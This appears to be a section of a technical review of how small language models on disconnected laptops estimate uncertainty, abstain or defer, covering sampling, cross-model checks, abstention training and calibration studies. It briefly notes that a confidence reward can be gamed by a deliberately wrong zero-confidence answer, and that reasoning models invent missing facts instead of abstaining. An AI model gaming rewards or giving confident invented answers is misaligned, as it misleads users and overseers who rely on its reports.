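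The study compared seven approaches:

- The baseline takes one answer from the small model.
- Three early-stopping methods accept a short answer if a token-level signal is confident enough, and otherwise let the small model keep writing. The signals are token entropy, the highest token probability, and the gap between the two highest.
- Token-entropy routing passes the question to the expert when token entropy is high.
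- Semantic early stopping draws five samples and accepts the most common answer if semantic entropy is low. Otherwise the small model writes a full answer.
- Semantic routing also draws five samples, but passes the question to the expert if semantic entropy is high.

Mudgal set each threshold at the average score of the questions the small model got right in a practice set of 15. A model that got only 3 of the 15 right would have a threshold based on three scores.

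Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers in 32 of the 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark. All three exceptions came from Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-0.5B belongs to three pairs and SmolLM2-360M to two, so the 35 combinations cover only 20 distinct combinations of small model and benchmark.

Mudgal concludes that token-level signals are useless in models this small, but the sampling results cast doubt on the entropy measurements. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answers D with a token entropy of 0.000, yet its five samples are D, A, B, D and C. If the model gave D a probability above 0.999, all five samples would be D more than 99% of the time. The sampled runs may have differed from the single run, since semantic routing used about 640 tokens per question, which equals five answers at the 128-token limit, whereas Mudgal describes typical multiple-choice answers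 as two to five tokens long. The software may also have recorded entropy incorrectly. A developer should measure option probabilities directly before deciding they are useless.

Semantic routing had the best accuracy in 13 of the 35 combinations, more than any other approach. It raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The largest gains came from pairing SmolLM2-360M with Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini, which raised accuracy by 26 points on average and by 50 on each of the science sets. When SmolLM2-360M passed its questions to a 1.7-billion-parameter model from its own family, the average gain was only 3 points, so most of the improvement depends on how good the expert model is.

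Without an expert, sampling improved accuracy very little. Semantic early stopping, which uses only the small model, raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points across the 35 combinations. Early stopping on token entropy raised it by 2.5 points, even though that signal was nearly always close to zero. Differences of this size are probably noise. Each combination had 20 to 50 questions, and with 20 questions a single answer changes accuracy by 5 points. SmolLM2-360M's baseline on WinoGrande was 70% in one pair and 40% in the other, with the same model and method.

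Some replies were probably unreadable as well, since Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. Unreadable replies can also look like uncertainty. Mudgal reports a semantic entropy of 1.37 bits for one BoolQ question. Five yes-or-no answers can produce at most 0.97 bits, from a 3–2 split, so at least one sample must have fallen into a third group.

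Semantic routing is a form of deferral, so a disconnected laptop can use it only if the expert model is on the same laptop. The expert could then answer every question itself, without the five samples. None of the seven approaches tests this option, so the study doesn't show that a unit with room for Phi-3.5-mini has any reason to run SmolLM2-360M first.

Gemma3-1B is the most worrying case for a unit that relies on repetition. Its semantic entropy was near zero on all five benchmarks, yet between 35% and 60% of its baseline answers were wrong.

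### Asking again with an "I don't know" option

The software can change the prompt slightly, rather than repeat it exactly, and check whether the answer stays the same. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask a model a multiple-choice question once with its four options, and again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position as a fifth. The software returns the answer if the model picks it both times and withholds it otherwise. The method takes two queries and needs no threshold or access to the logits.

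Researchers tested Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 1,600 answers in all. Wrong answers fell from 40.25% of all questions to 20.12%, and precision, the share of given answers that are right, rose from 59.75% to 68.40%.

Coverage follows approximately from these two results, since the error rate over all questions equals coverage × (1 − precision):

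coverage ≈ 20.12 / (100 − 68.40) ≈ 64%

This figure is too low because the published precision is an average of 16 percentages, weighted equally regardless of how many answers each test had. The paper's counts of unchanged answers show that the models answered 1,129 of 1,600 questions, or 71%. Second Guess withheld 322 of the 644 wrong answers and 149 of the 956 right ones.

The results vary greatly with the difficulty of the questions. The table combines the four models, so each row starts from 400 answers.

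| Benchmark | Wrong before | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 21.5% | 86.0% | 15.7% | 24 of 314 |
| QASC (science facts in combination) | 31.3% | 83.5% | 25.1% | 25 of 275 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 46.0% | 65.3% | 31.8% | 38 of 216 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 62.3% | 47.5% | 53.2% | 62 of 151 |

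Second Guess removed the largest share of errors on SuperGPQA, but more than half of the remaining answers were still wrong. A soldier who trusted every stable answer would do worst on the hardest subjects.

The models chose "I don't know" only 32 times in 1,600, including 11 times when their original answer was right. Nearly all the benefit came from the 439 cases in which a model switched to another of the original options. The new option may work mainly by shifting the other options to new letters. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test a second prompt that only reordered the options, or one that added an irrelevant fifth option, so the wording "I don't know" may not matter.

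They also compared Second Guess with a threshold on token entropy, which withheld 12.8% of answers, while Second Guess withheld 29.4%. About 64% of the answers withheld on entropy were wrong, compared with 68% for Second Guess. A confidence score usually catches fewer errors per withheld answer as it withholds more, so Second Guess probably has a real advantage, but a fair test would have both methods withhold the same share of answers.

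Another comparison seems to contain a mistake that favors self-evaluation, a rival method in which the model checks its own answer in a second query. The paper's main measure, composite risk, counts both wrong answers and right answers that a method withholds. The published composite risk for self-evaluation always equals its error rate, as though it never withheld a right answer. But Llama-3.1-8B's figures on CommonsenseQA imply that self-evaluation reduced its right answers from 80 to 58 per 100 questions. Counting the missing 22 would raise the composite risk there from 9% to 31%, compared with 21% for Second Guess.

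Second Guess still reduced errors after models were trained further on the subject. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each benchmark, the method lowered errors from 31.88% to 17.38% of questions. A threshold on token entropy barely changed composite risk in these models. The result for Second Guess is encouraging for developers who train a public model on military documents, although nobody has tried the method on military questions. Second Guess also needs a list of answer options. A medic's question about a dose has none, so the software would have to rephrase the question and compare the meaning of the answers.

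### Why a unanimous answer can still be wrong

Half of the wrong answers in the Second Guess experiment stayed the same on the second prompt. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A model answers 100 questions five times each, and the software gives an answer only if all five match.

- The model knows the answer to 60 questions, and each sample is right with probability 0.95.
- It has a misconception about 20. Each sample gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.90 and a different wrong answer otherwise.
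- It guesses at random among four options on the last 20.

A single sample per question would get 57 known questions and 5 guesses right, for an accuracy of 62%. With five samples, the chance of a unanimous right answer to a known question is 0.95⁵ = 0.774. The chance that the model repeats its misconception five times is 0.90⁵ = 0.590. Five random guesses agree with probability 4 × 0.25⁵ = 0.004. The expected results are:

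| Questions | Number | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Misconceived | 20 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| Guessed | 20 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| Total | 100 | 46.4 | 11.9 | 41.7 |

Requiring all five samples to match raises accuracy to about 80% (46.4 correct out of 58.3 answered per 100 questions), with coverage of 58%. This removes nearly all the guesses, but more than 99% of the remaining errors are misconceptions, which all reach the user with an agreement rate of 1. Accepting answers when at least four of the five samples match raises coverage to 78% but lowers accuracy to 75%, because it readmits misconceptions along with known answers.

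More samples help only if the model repeats its misconceptions less consistently than the facts it has learned. If it repeated both 95% of the time, no number of samples would distinguish them. All five samples come from the same parameters and training data, and differ only in the random choice of tokens. Sampling shows what the model tends to answer, and a false belief picked up in training affects every sample, so agreement among them isn't independent evidence that the answer is right. For the same reason, training a model on its own agreement rate could teach it to be confident in its misconceptions.

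Real models make many errors of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples and the model's most probable answer had the same wrong meaning. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Part of this drop follows from the definition, because an error on which all samples agree has an entropy of about 0 and can hardly rank as more doubtful than a right answer.

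The results for other signals are more informative, since the definition doesn't determine them. On self-consistent errors, token probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, and P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, had 0.53 to 0.75. A probe trained on questions from the same benchmark reached 0.75 to 0.86. The model seems to contain some information about these errors that repeating the question doesn't reveal.

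*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar weakness in answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. Self-consistency over ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through all ten samples. The entropy of the final layer's output, which reflects the small probability left for other tokens, did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen-8B.

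### A second small model as the check

A different model has different training, so it may not share the misconception. If both models fit on the laptop, one can check the other without a network link.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. The paper's score adds the disagreement among a model's own answers to its extra disagreement with the other models. This score had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement alone on all ten benchmarks, with gains of up to 0.15. Accuracy improved less. When the models answered 80% of questions, it rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA.

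On TruthfulQA, accuracy at the same coverage fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of acceptable answers, which makes correct answers look like disagreement. Another possible cause is that several models learned the misconceptions behind TruthfulQA's questions from the same kinds of web text.

Gorbett and Jana use a cheaper check, in which the second model reads the first model's answer instead of writing its own. The software records the probability that the second model gives to each of the answer's T tokens and calculates

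cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the result is 2. If it gives every token 0.01, the result is 100, and the software flags the answer. In the paper's illustration, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability.

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.611 for semantic entropy over ten samples from the first model. With Qwen2.5-7B checking OLMo-7B, cross-model perplexity reached 0.896, while OLMo-7B's own token entropy was at chance. Asking the second model the same question and comparing answers worked about as well on MMLU (0.756) and much better on mathematics (0.898, against 0.623 for cross-model perplexity).

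The check can also do worse than chance. When Qwen2.5-7B was used to check Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with supporting text, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral-7B's own token entropy. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana think both models lacked much of the same knowledge.

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance). The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. Some of this agreement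 may come from faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed.

Tan and colleagues report a more hopeful result. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But a 70-billion-parameter model stores far more knowledge than any second model likely to run on the same laptop, so a second small model would probably share more of these errors.

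In the example with 100 questions, suppose the software answers only if the first model's answers are unanimous and a second model agrees with them. The second model is right on 90% of the known questions, and when it errs on a misconceived question, it picks the same wrong answer as the first model 60% of the time, the rate from the first leaderboard. If it errs on half of the misconceived questions, accuracy among the answers given rises from 80% with self-agreement alone to about 92%, with coverage of 45%. If it errs on all of them, accuracy is about 86%, with coverage of 49%. In both cases, some misconceptions still pass the check, and the software answers fewer than half of the questions.

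The checker will usually be the weaker model, because a unit would want its best one to write the answers. Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker less accurate than the model it checked. Hamidieh and colleagues found that a second model with 0.43 times as many parameters as Mistral-7B still improved the ranking, though larger ones helped more. Tan and colleagues added a 3-billion-parameter checker to a probe on Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.825 to 0.836 with a Qwen checker and to 0.845 with a Llama checker.

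## Training a small model to say it does not know

A developer can train a small model to withhold doubtful answers or to write a low confidence figure beside them, rather than filter its answers afterward by repeating the question or using a second model. This training has to overcome a strong tendency to answer. In the Second Guess experiment, small models rarely picked "I don't know" even when the prompt offered it.

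### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate its training text. It can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but people's birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors. A model would probably have the same problem with a torque setting that appears in only one maintenance manual.

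In the second stage, developers tune the model to be useful and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

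*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences can also reward a model more for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's cloud models on the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. The last column follows from the other three.

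| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that the prompt state what a mistake costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the evaluator demands. The average score for answering is then

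p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

On the medic's laptop, t could be 0.80, the confidence level below which the unit wants a dose checked. A wrong dose then loses the model 0.80/0.20 = 4 points.

| Chance that the dose is right | Average score, usual rule | Average score, 4-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | −1.25 | Abstain |
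| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Either |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.65 | Answer |

Anyone who adopts the rule should calculate the penalty from the formula, because Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile when confidence is above about 0.67.

With a threshold of 0.50, a wrong answer loses one point. The two OpenAI models would then score −4 (the cautious one) and −51 per 100 SimpleQA questions, both below the 0 that a program would score by always writing "I don't know". Neither model was told of a penalty, so either might have abstained more if the prompt had mentioned one. An evaluator can check this by running the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether the error rate among the answers falls as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to adjust in this way behavioral calibration.

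*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument further. The argument identifies the best policy for a test-taker that can estimate p, but Shen's results showed that small models often can't, so telling them to answer only when they are more than 80% confident may have little effect. The rule is still useful to a buyer, who can apply it in an acceptance test without waiting for public benchmarks to change. The three-mark scoring used for EdgeRunner 20B has no separate mark for a sensible "I don't know".

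### Three ways to train abstention

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer asks the model questions with known answers, keeps each right answer as a training target, and replaces each wrong one with "I don't know". This needs an answer key, and the developer must relabel the questions for each model, because another model, or the same one after more training, will get different questions wrong.

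Fine-tuning can make a model abstain too often. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 pharmacology questions wrong and can't distinguish the hard ones from the easy ones. Fine-tuning then trains it to reply "I don't know" to such questions 60% of the time. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always gives the most likely reply, so it abstains on all 100 questions and loses 40 right answers. If it had got only 40 wrong, it would answer all 100. The mix of questions in the training set therefore determines when the model abstains, and the unit can't adjust this later.

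An abstention token avoids part of this problem. The developer adds one token to the model's vocabulary and trains the model to give it a high probability when its answer would be wrong. Software can compute that probability from the logits, and the unit can change the threshold for abstaining without retraining. The method requires open weights and enough training for the model to learn how to use the new token. Raising the token's probability lowers the probability of real answers, so heavy training can suppress answers that the model used to get right.

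Reinforcement learning can reward calibrated confidence directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, a scoring program checks the answer, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One suitable reward is

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is 0.70, stating 0.95 costs 0.27 on average, while stating 0.70 costs 0.21, the lowest possible. The first y stops the model from gaming the rule. Without it, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect score. With it, that reply earns 0, while an honest attempt earns an average of 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49.

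This method needs an answer key and many generated answers, so it takes more resources than fine-tuning. A model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones gets the highest reward by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It would then be as well calibrated as Model A, but its confidence would be just as useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

All three methods need questions that the model gets wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) describe the same difficulty with probes in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. If the model gets nearly all the training questions right, a probe has almost no examples of failure and can overestimate confidence on unfamiliar subjects. They tested this case with 1,000 easy questions that three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters answered with more than 90% accuracy.

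To remedy this, they make a copy of the model less confident, either by adding random noise to its attention layers or by training it to forget the material. They train the probe on the impaired copy and use it on the original. They report notably better calibration on hard questions, with little loss on easy ones. Writing new hard questions instead would be expensive. Hager and colleagues put the cost of the graduate-level GPQA test at about $120,000 for 398 questions, or about $300 each, and a test of combat medicine would also need experts to write it.

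Training a model on a particular subject can also disrupt its abstention. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of invented answers and later raised it. A developer who trains a public model on military documents should therefore measure abstention after the last round of training.

### An attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to report its own reliability

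Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested fine-tuning on Google's Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the plan and stopping rule. Before fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence was almost useless. It answered 57.2% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly but gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and counted the right ones. The count set the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this target depends on how many answers are right, not on how many agree. If the model repeats a misconception ten times, the agreement rate is 100% but the target is 5%. The method could therefore teach a model to doubt its misconceptions, which repeated questioning can't do, but the developer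 must already know the right answers to the training questions.

Under the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, and the model learned to write a high confidence figure every time. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%, a result that met Cacioli's own rule for stopping.

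Cacioli then restored the 893 excluded questions and retrained the model, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. The retrained model almost always gave one of two confidence figures. It wrote 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494, of which 22.3% were right.

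The table shows roughly what a user would see from 1,000 questions if the software displayed only the answers marked 95%.

| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Questions left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answering everything | 572 | 428 | 0 |
| Retrained model, showing answers marked 95% | 384 | 114 | 502 |

The user avoids 314 wrong answers but loses 188 right ones, and 23% of the answers the user sees are still wrong. About 110 of the lost answers are ones the model still got right but marked 5%. Most of the others were lost because the training itself lowered accuracy.

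A probe did better than retraining with the same 2,000 labelled questions. On the untouched model, the probe configuration Cacioli had designated as primary reached an AUROC of 0.805, and the best of the six configurations reached 0.837, with no loss of accuracy. There is therefore little reason to use the retrained model on a laptop that exposes the model's activations. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample self-consistency, but that figure appears to depend on the number of right answers among the ten, which someone using the model in the field would not know.

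The confidence signal carried over poorly to other subjects. On 498 MMLU questions, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, but 77.4% matches 364 right answers among the 470 replies the software could read. If the 28 unreadable replies count as wrong, accuracy is 73.1%. The shuffled control's 56.1% matches 37 right answers among only 66 readable replies, too few to show that the confidence targets caused the gain. The rescue also came after the planned test had failed and used one model and one training run, so it needs replication.

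### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

If a medic leaves out the casualty's weight, a model that knows the pharmacology still has no sound basis for a dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. These questions may lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, have no agreed answer, or depend on personal opinion. A model that recognizes such questions could still fail to predict which answerable ones it will get wrong, and vice versa.

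The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model withholds a definite answer. A reply counts as withholding if it admits ignorance, points out the missing detail or answers only part of the question. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

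Average recall barely improved with size among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A unit that loses its link to a larger model of the same family in a data center may therefore lose much knowledge but little of its ability to notice badly posed questions. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. They compared two reasoning models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention recall fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem. When the team gave the 32-billion-parameter model more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell.

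Kirichenko and colleagues found similar evidence in a small model. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, which was trained in stages from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Training on example replies and then on human preferences generally improved abstention recall, except on questions with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced it. That stage rewarded verifiably correct answers but gave no reward for recognizing that a question could not be answered.

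Reasoning models seem to detect some unanswerable problems. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that they register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. Software on a laptop could search the reasoning for doubt, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that this also flagged more answerable questions, especially for a model trained to write "Wait" and criticize itself. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. It requires no training, so a developer should probably try it first.

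### Policy refusal and military tuning

Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish abstention from policy refusals. Developers of military models want to reduce policy refusals. For example, a public model may refuse to tell a soldier about the effects of a weapon, even though the soldier has a legitimate reason to ask.

Tuning a model to refuse less could also make it less likely to say it does not know, since it may use the same words for both. Training that penalizes every reply beginning "I can't answer" may remove admissions of ignorance as well as unwanted refusals. Training only on sensitive questions with known answers might leave abstention unchanged. The EdgeRunner paper gives no abstention rate before or after tuning, and AbstentionBench includes no model tuned to refuse less, so neither shows whether such tuning affects abstention.

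A developer could use pairs of questions to test whether tuning a model to refuse less also makes it invent more answers. One question might ask for the safe distance from an explosion of a stated size, and its partner would leave out the size. A well-tuned model would answer the first and respond to the second by asking for the size. The developer would run the pairs before and after tuning and compare the numbers of refusals and invented answers.

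### Recognizing that no tool applies

A model that operates software also has to recognize when to do nothing. If a soldier asks for a resupply and the laptop has no tool for sending requests, the closest match might be a tool that edits the supply list. Using that tool would change the records without ordering anything.

*Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (Lee, 2026) tested this problem with a catalog of 70 actions on a device and 600 requests in Korean and English. The basic router compares three-character sequences in the request with those in each action's description and returns the closest match. It takes 0.14 milliseconds, compared with about 1.1 seconds for a 4-billion-parameter model on a graphics card. It chose the right action for 162 of 164 requests that used the catalog's wording, but for only 85 of 166 paraphrases.

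The router's larger weakness is that it always picks the closest match, even when no tool applies. Of the 150 requests that needed an outside server, it sent 134 to a local tool. Lee then added a separate gate that checks whether any tool applies before the router chooses one, which cut these errors to 12.

The router's own scores, combined with the length of the request, did poorly at separating paraphrased valid requests from those outside the catalog, with an AUROC of 0.697. A 278-megabyte language encoder, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, reached 0.806 and added about 14 milliseconds. The final design kept 376 of the 600 requests on the device. With the link down, the other 224 would have to wait or go unserved. The design sent 9 of the 150 server requests to a local tool and asked the user for a confirmation or a missing detail in about a fifth of cases. Lee wrote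 all the requests and simulated a user who always recognized the right tool, so real users may produce more errors.

Adding an "Other" option to the list doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each with 4 billion parameters, that choose from fixed options instead of writing free text. Each model had 15 ordinary options and one fallback. The right category had its own option in one version of a request and belonged under the fallback in the other. The prompt defined the fallback either by listing its categories or, equivalently, by excluding the ordinary ones.

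In a separate test, one model, Intern-Decision, correctly classified 329 of 500 questions. On those 329, it chose the right option 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option, but only 23.1% when the category belonged under a fallback option defined by exclusion. Another model, JevK5, chose the fallback in only 14.8% of such cases even when the prompt supplied the correct category, so recognizing the category wasn't the main difficulty.

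Lowering the score at which the software accepts a fallback defined by exclusion raised Intern-Decision's correct use of that fallback from 22.6% to 75.6% across all 500 questions, but it also raised unnecessary use from 1.4% to 20.6%.

The models also failed to apply an explicit rule for deferral. Xie and colleagues gave them the estimated quality of a fast and a slow model, the extra cost of the slow one, and a formula for choosing between them. Each request had two versions, which weighted cost differently so that the correct choice changed. None of the four models got both versions of any request right. Two got every pair right once the prompt included the results of the calculation.

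These results support applying the rule in ordinary code. Intern-Decision handled both versions correctly for 65.8% of questions when it only named the category and a fixed table selected the option, compared with 21.0% when it applied the exclusion rule itself. Misclassified questions still reached the fallback unnecessarily in 22.8% of cases.

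## How calibration changes with model size

A developer can change a model's training or prompt, but the laptop's memory limits the model's size. If smaller models are worse calibrated as well as less accurate, a unit that loses its link to a large model loses both that model's knowledge and its more trustworthy confidence figures.

The belief that small models are worse calibrated comes largely from multiple-choice work in 2022. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) credits Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and two later papers with observing that the probabilities models assign to answer letters can become better calibrated as models grow. That older observation concerned base models, which have only learned to continue text, whereas a soldier would use a model trained further to follow instructions. It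 also doesn't cover the confidence a model states in its answers. Earlier work on image recognition pointed the other way. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that neural networks became more overconfident as their capacity grew, as *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah, 2026) recounts.

### Stated confidence stays near one level

Shen's laptop tests give the most direct comparison among small models. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE of stated confidence falls from 0.497 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.043 for Qwen2.5-7B.

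The last two columns of the table show each model's accuracy plus its ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average stated confidence minus accuracy, so the sum equals average stated confidence. If some bins are underconfident, the sum is somewhat higher than that average.

| Model | ECE, ARC | ECE, TruthfulQA | Accuracy + ECE, ARC | Accuracy + ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
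| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.497 | 0.631 | 0.834 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.210 | 0.412 | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.229 | 0.389 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.043 | 0.211 | 0.922 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.941 | 0.914 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.546 | 0.539 | 0.810 | 0.787 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.240 | 0.425 | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.164 | 0.401 | 0.922 | 0.908 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.942 | 0.912 |
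| Gemma3-4B | 0.224 | 0.541 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.068 | 0.262 | 0.960 | 0.933 |

ECE falls at 15 of the 16 steps up in size within a family, counting both benchmarks. It falls because larger models answer more questions correctly while their stated confidence hardly changes, which is also Shen's explanation. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size. On ARC, Qwen2.5-0.5B gets 34% of the questions right and states an average confidence of about 83%, while Qwen2.5-7B gets 88% right and states about 92%. Accuracy rises by 54 points and confidence by about 9, so the lower ECE does not show that larger models judge their own answers better.

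The same arithmetic explains the one exception. From 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5's accuracy on ARC rises by 8.5 points, but its average stated confidence seems to rise by about 10 points, so its ECE gets slightly worse.

A fixed level of confidence also makes ECE depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. Gemma3-4B's accuracy is 31 points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC, yet its sum is almost the same on both. The two sums differ by at most 0.034 for each of the eleven models.

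Karmakar and Chatterjee's results extend this to a third benchmark, MMLU-Pro, on which they tested three of the same models with a different prompt. Their figures give sums of 0.932 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.852 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.940 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, all within 0.03 of the sums from Shen's tests. The Qwen model looked almost perfectly calibrated on school science, with an ECE of 0.043, but its ECE on these hard exam questions was 0.673.

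A supplier could therefore report a low ECE for a military model simply because the test was easy. If a medic's questions were as hard for the model as MMLU-Pro, it would attach confidence figures of around 90% to answers that are right about a quarter of the time. Nobody has published data showing where military questions fall in difficulty between these civilian tests.

Shen ran only quantized versions of the models, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of lower precision. If quantization harms the smallest models most, part of the size trend is due to quantization.

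### Comparing sizes at equal accuracy

If accuracy explains the trend, the advantage of larger models should disappear on questions that models of every size get right equally often. Hager and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) on such questions. They took confidence scores from probes trained on easy questions and measured error with the Brier score, where lower is better.

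On the full MMLU-Pro test set, the larger models did better. With ordinary probes that read the activations after the answer, the Brier score fell from 0.423 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.387 for the 12-billion one and 0.265 for the 14-billion one. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 36.6% to 52.6% to 68.0%.

Hager and colleagues then kept only the questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. This left 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones for each model, an accuracy of 54.3%. On these questions the order reversed, and the Brier score got worse with each increase in size, with the bigger jump between 8 and 12 billion parameters.

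The reversal supports the view that accuracy produces the usual trend, but it is weak evidence that larger models are inherently worse calibrated. The comparison covers only three models, each from a different developer, so they differ in many ways besides size. The filter also keeps mostly very easy and very hard questions, as Hager and colleagues acknowledge.

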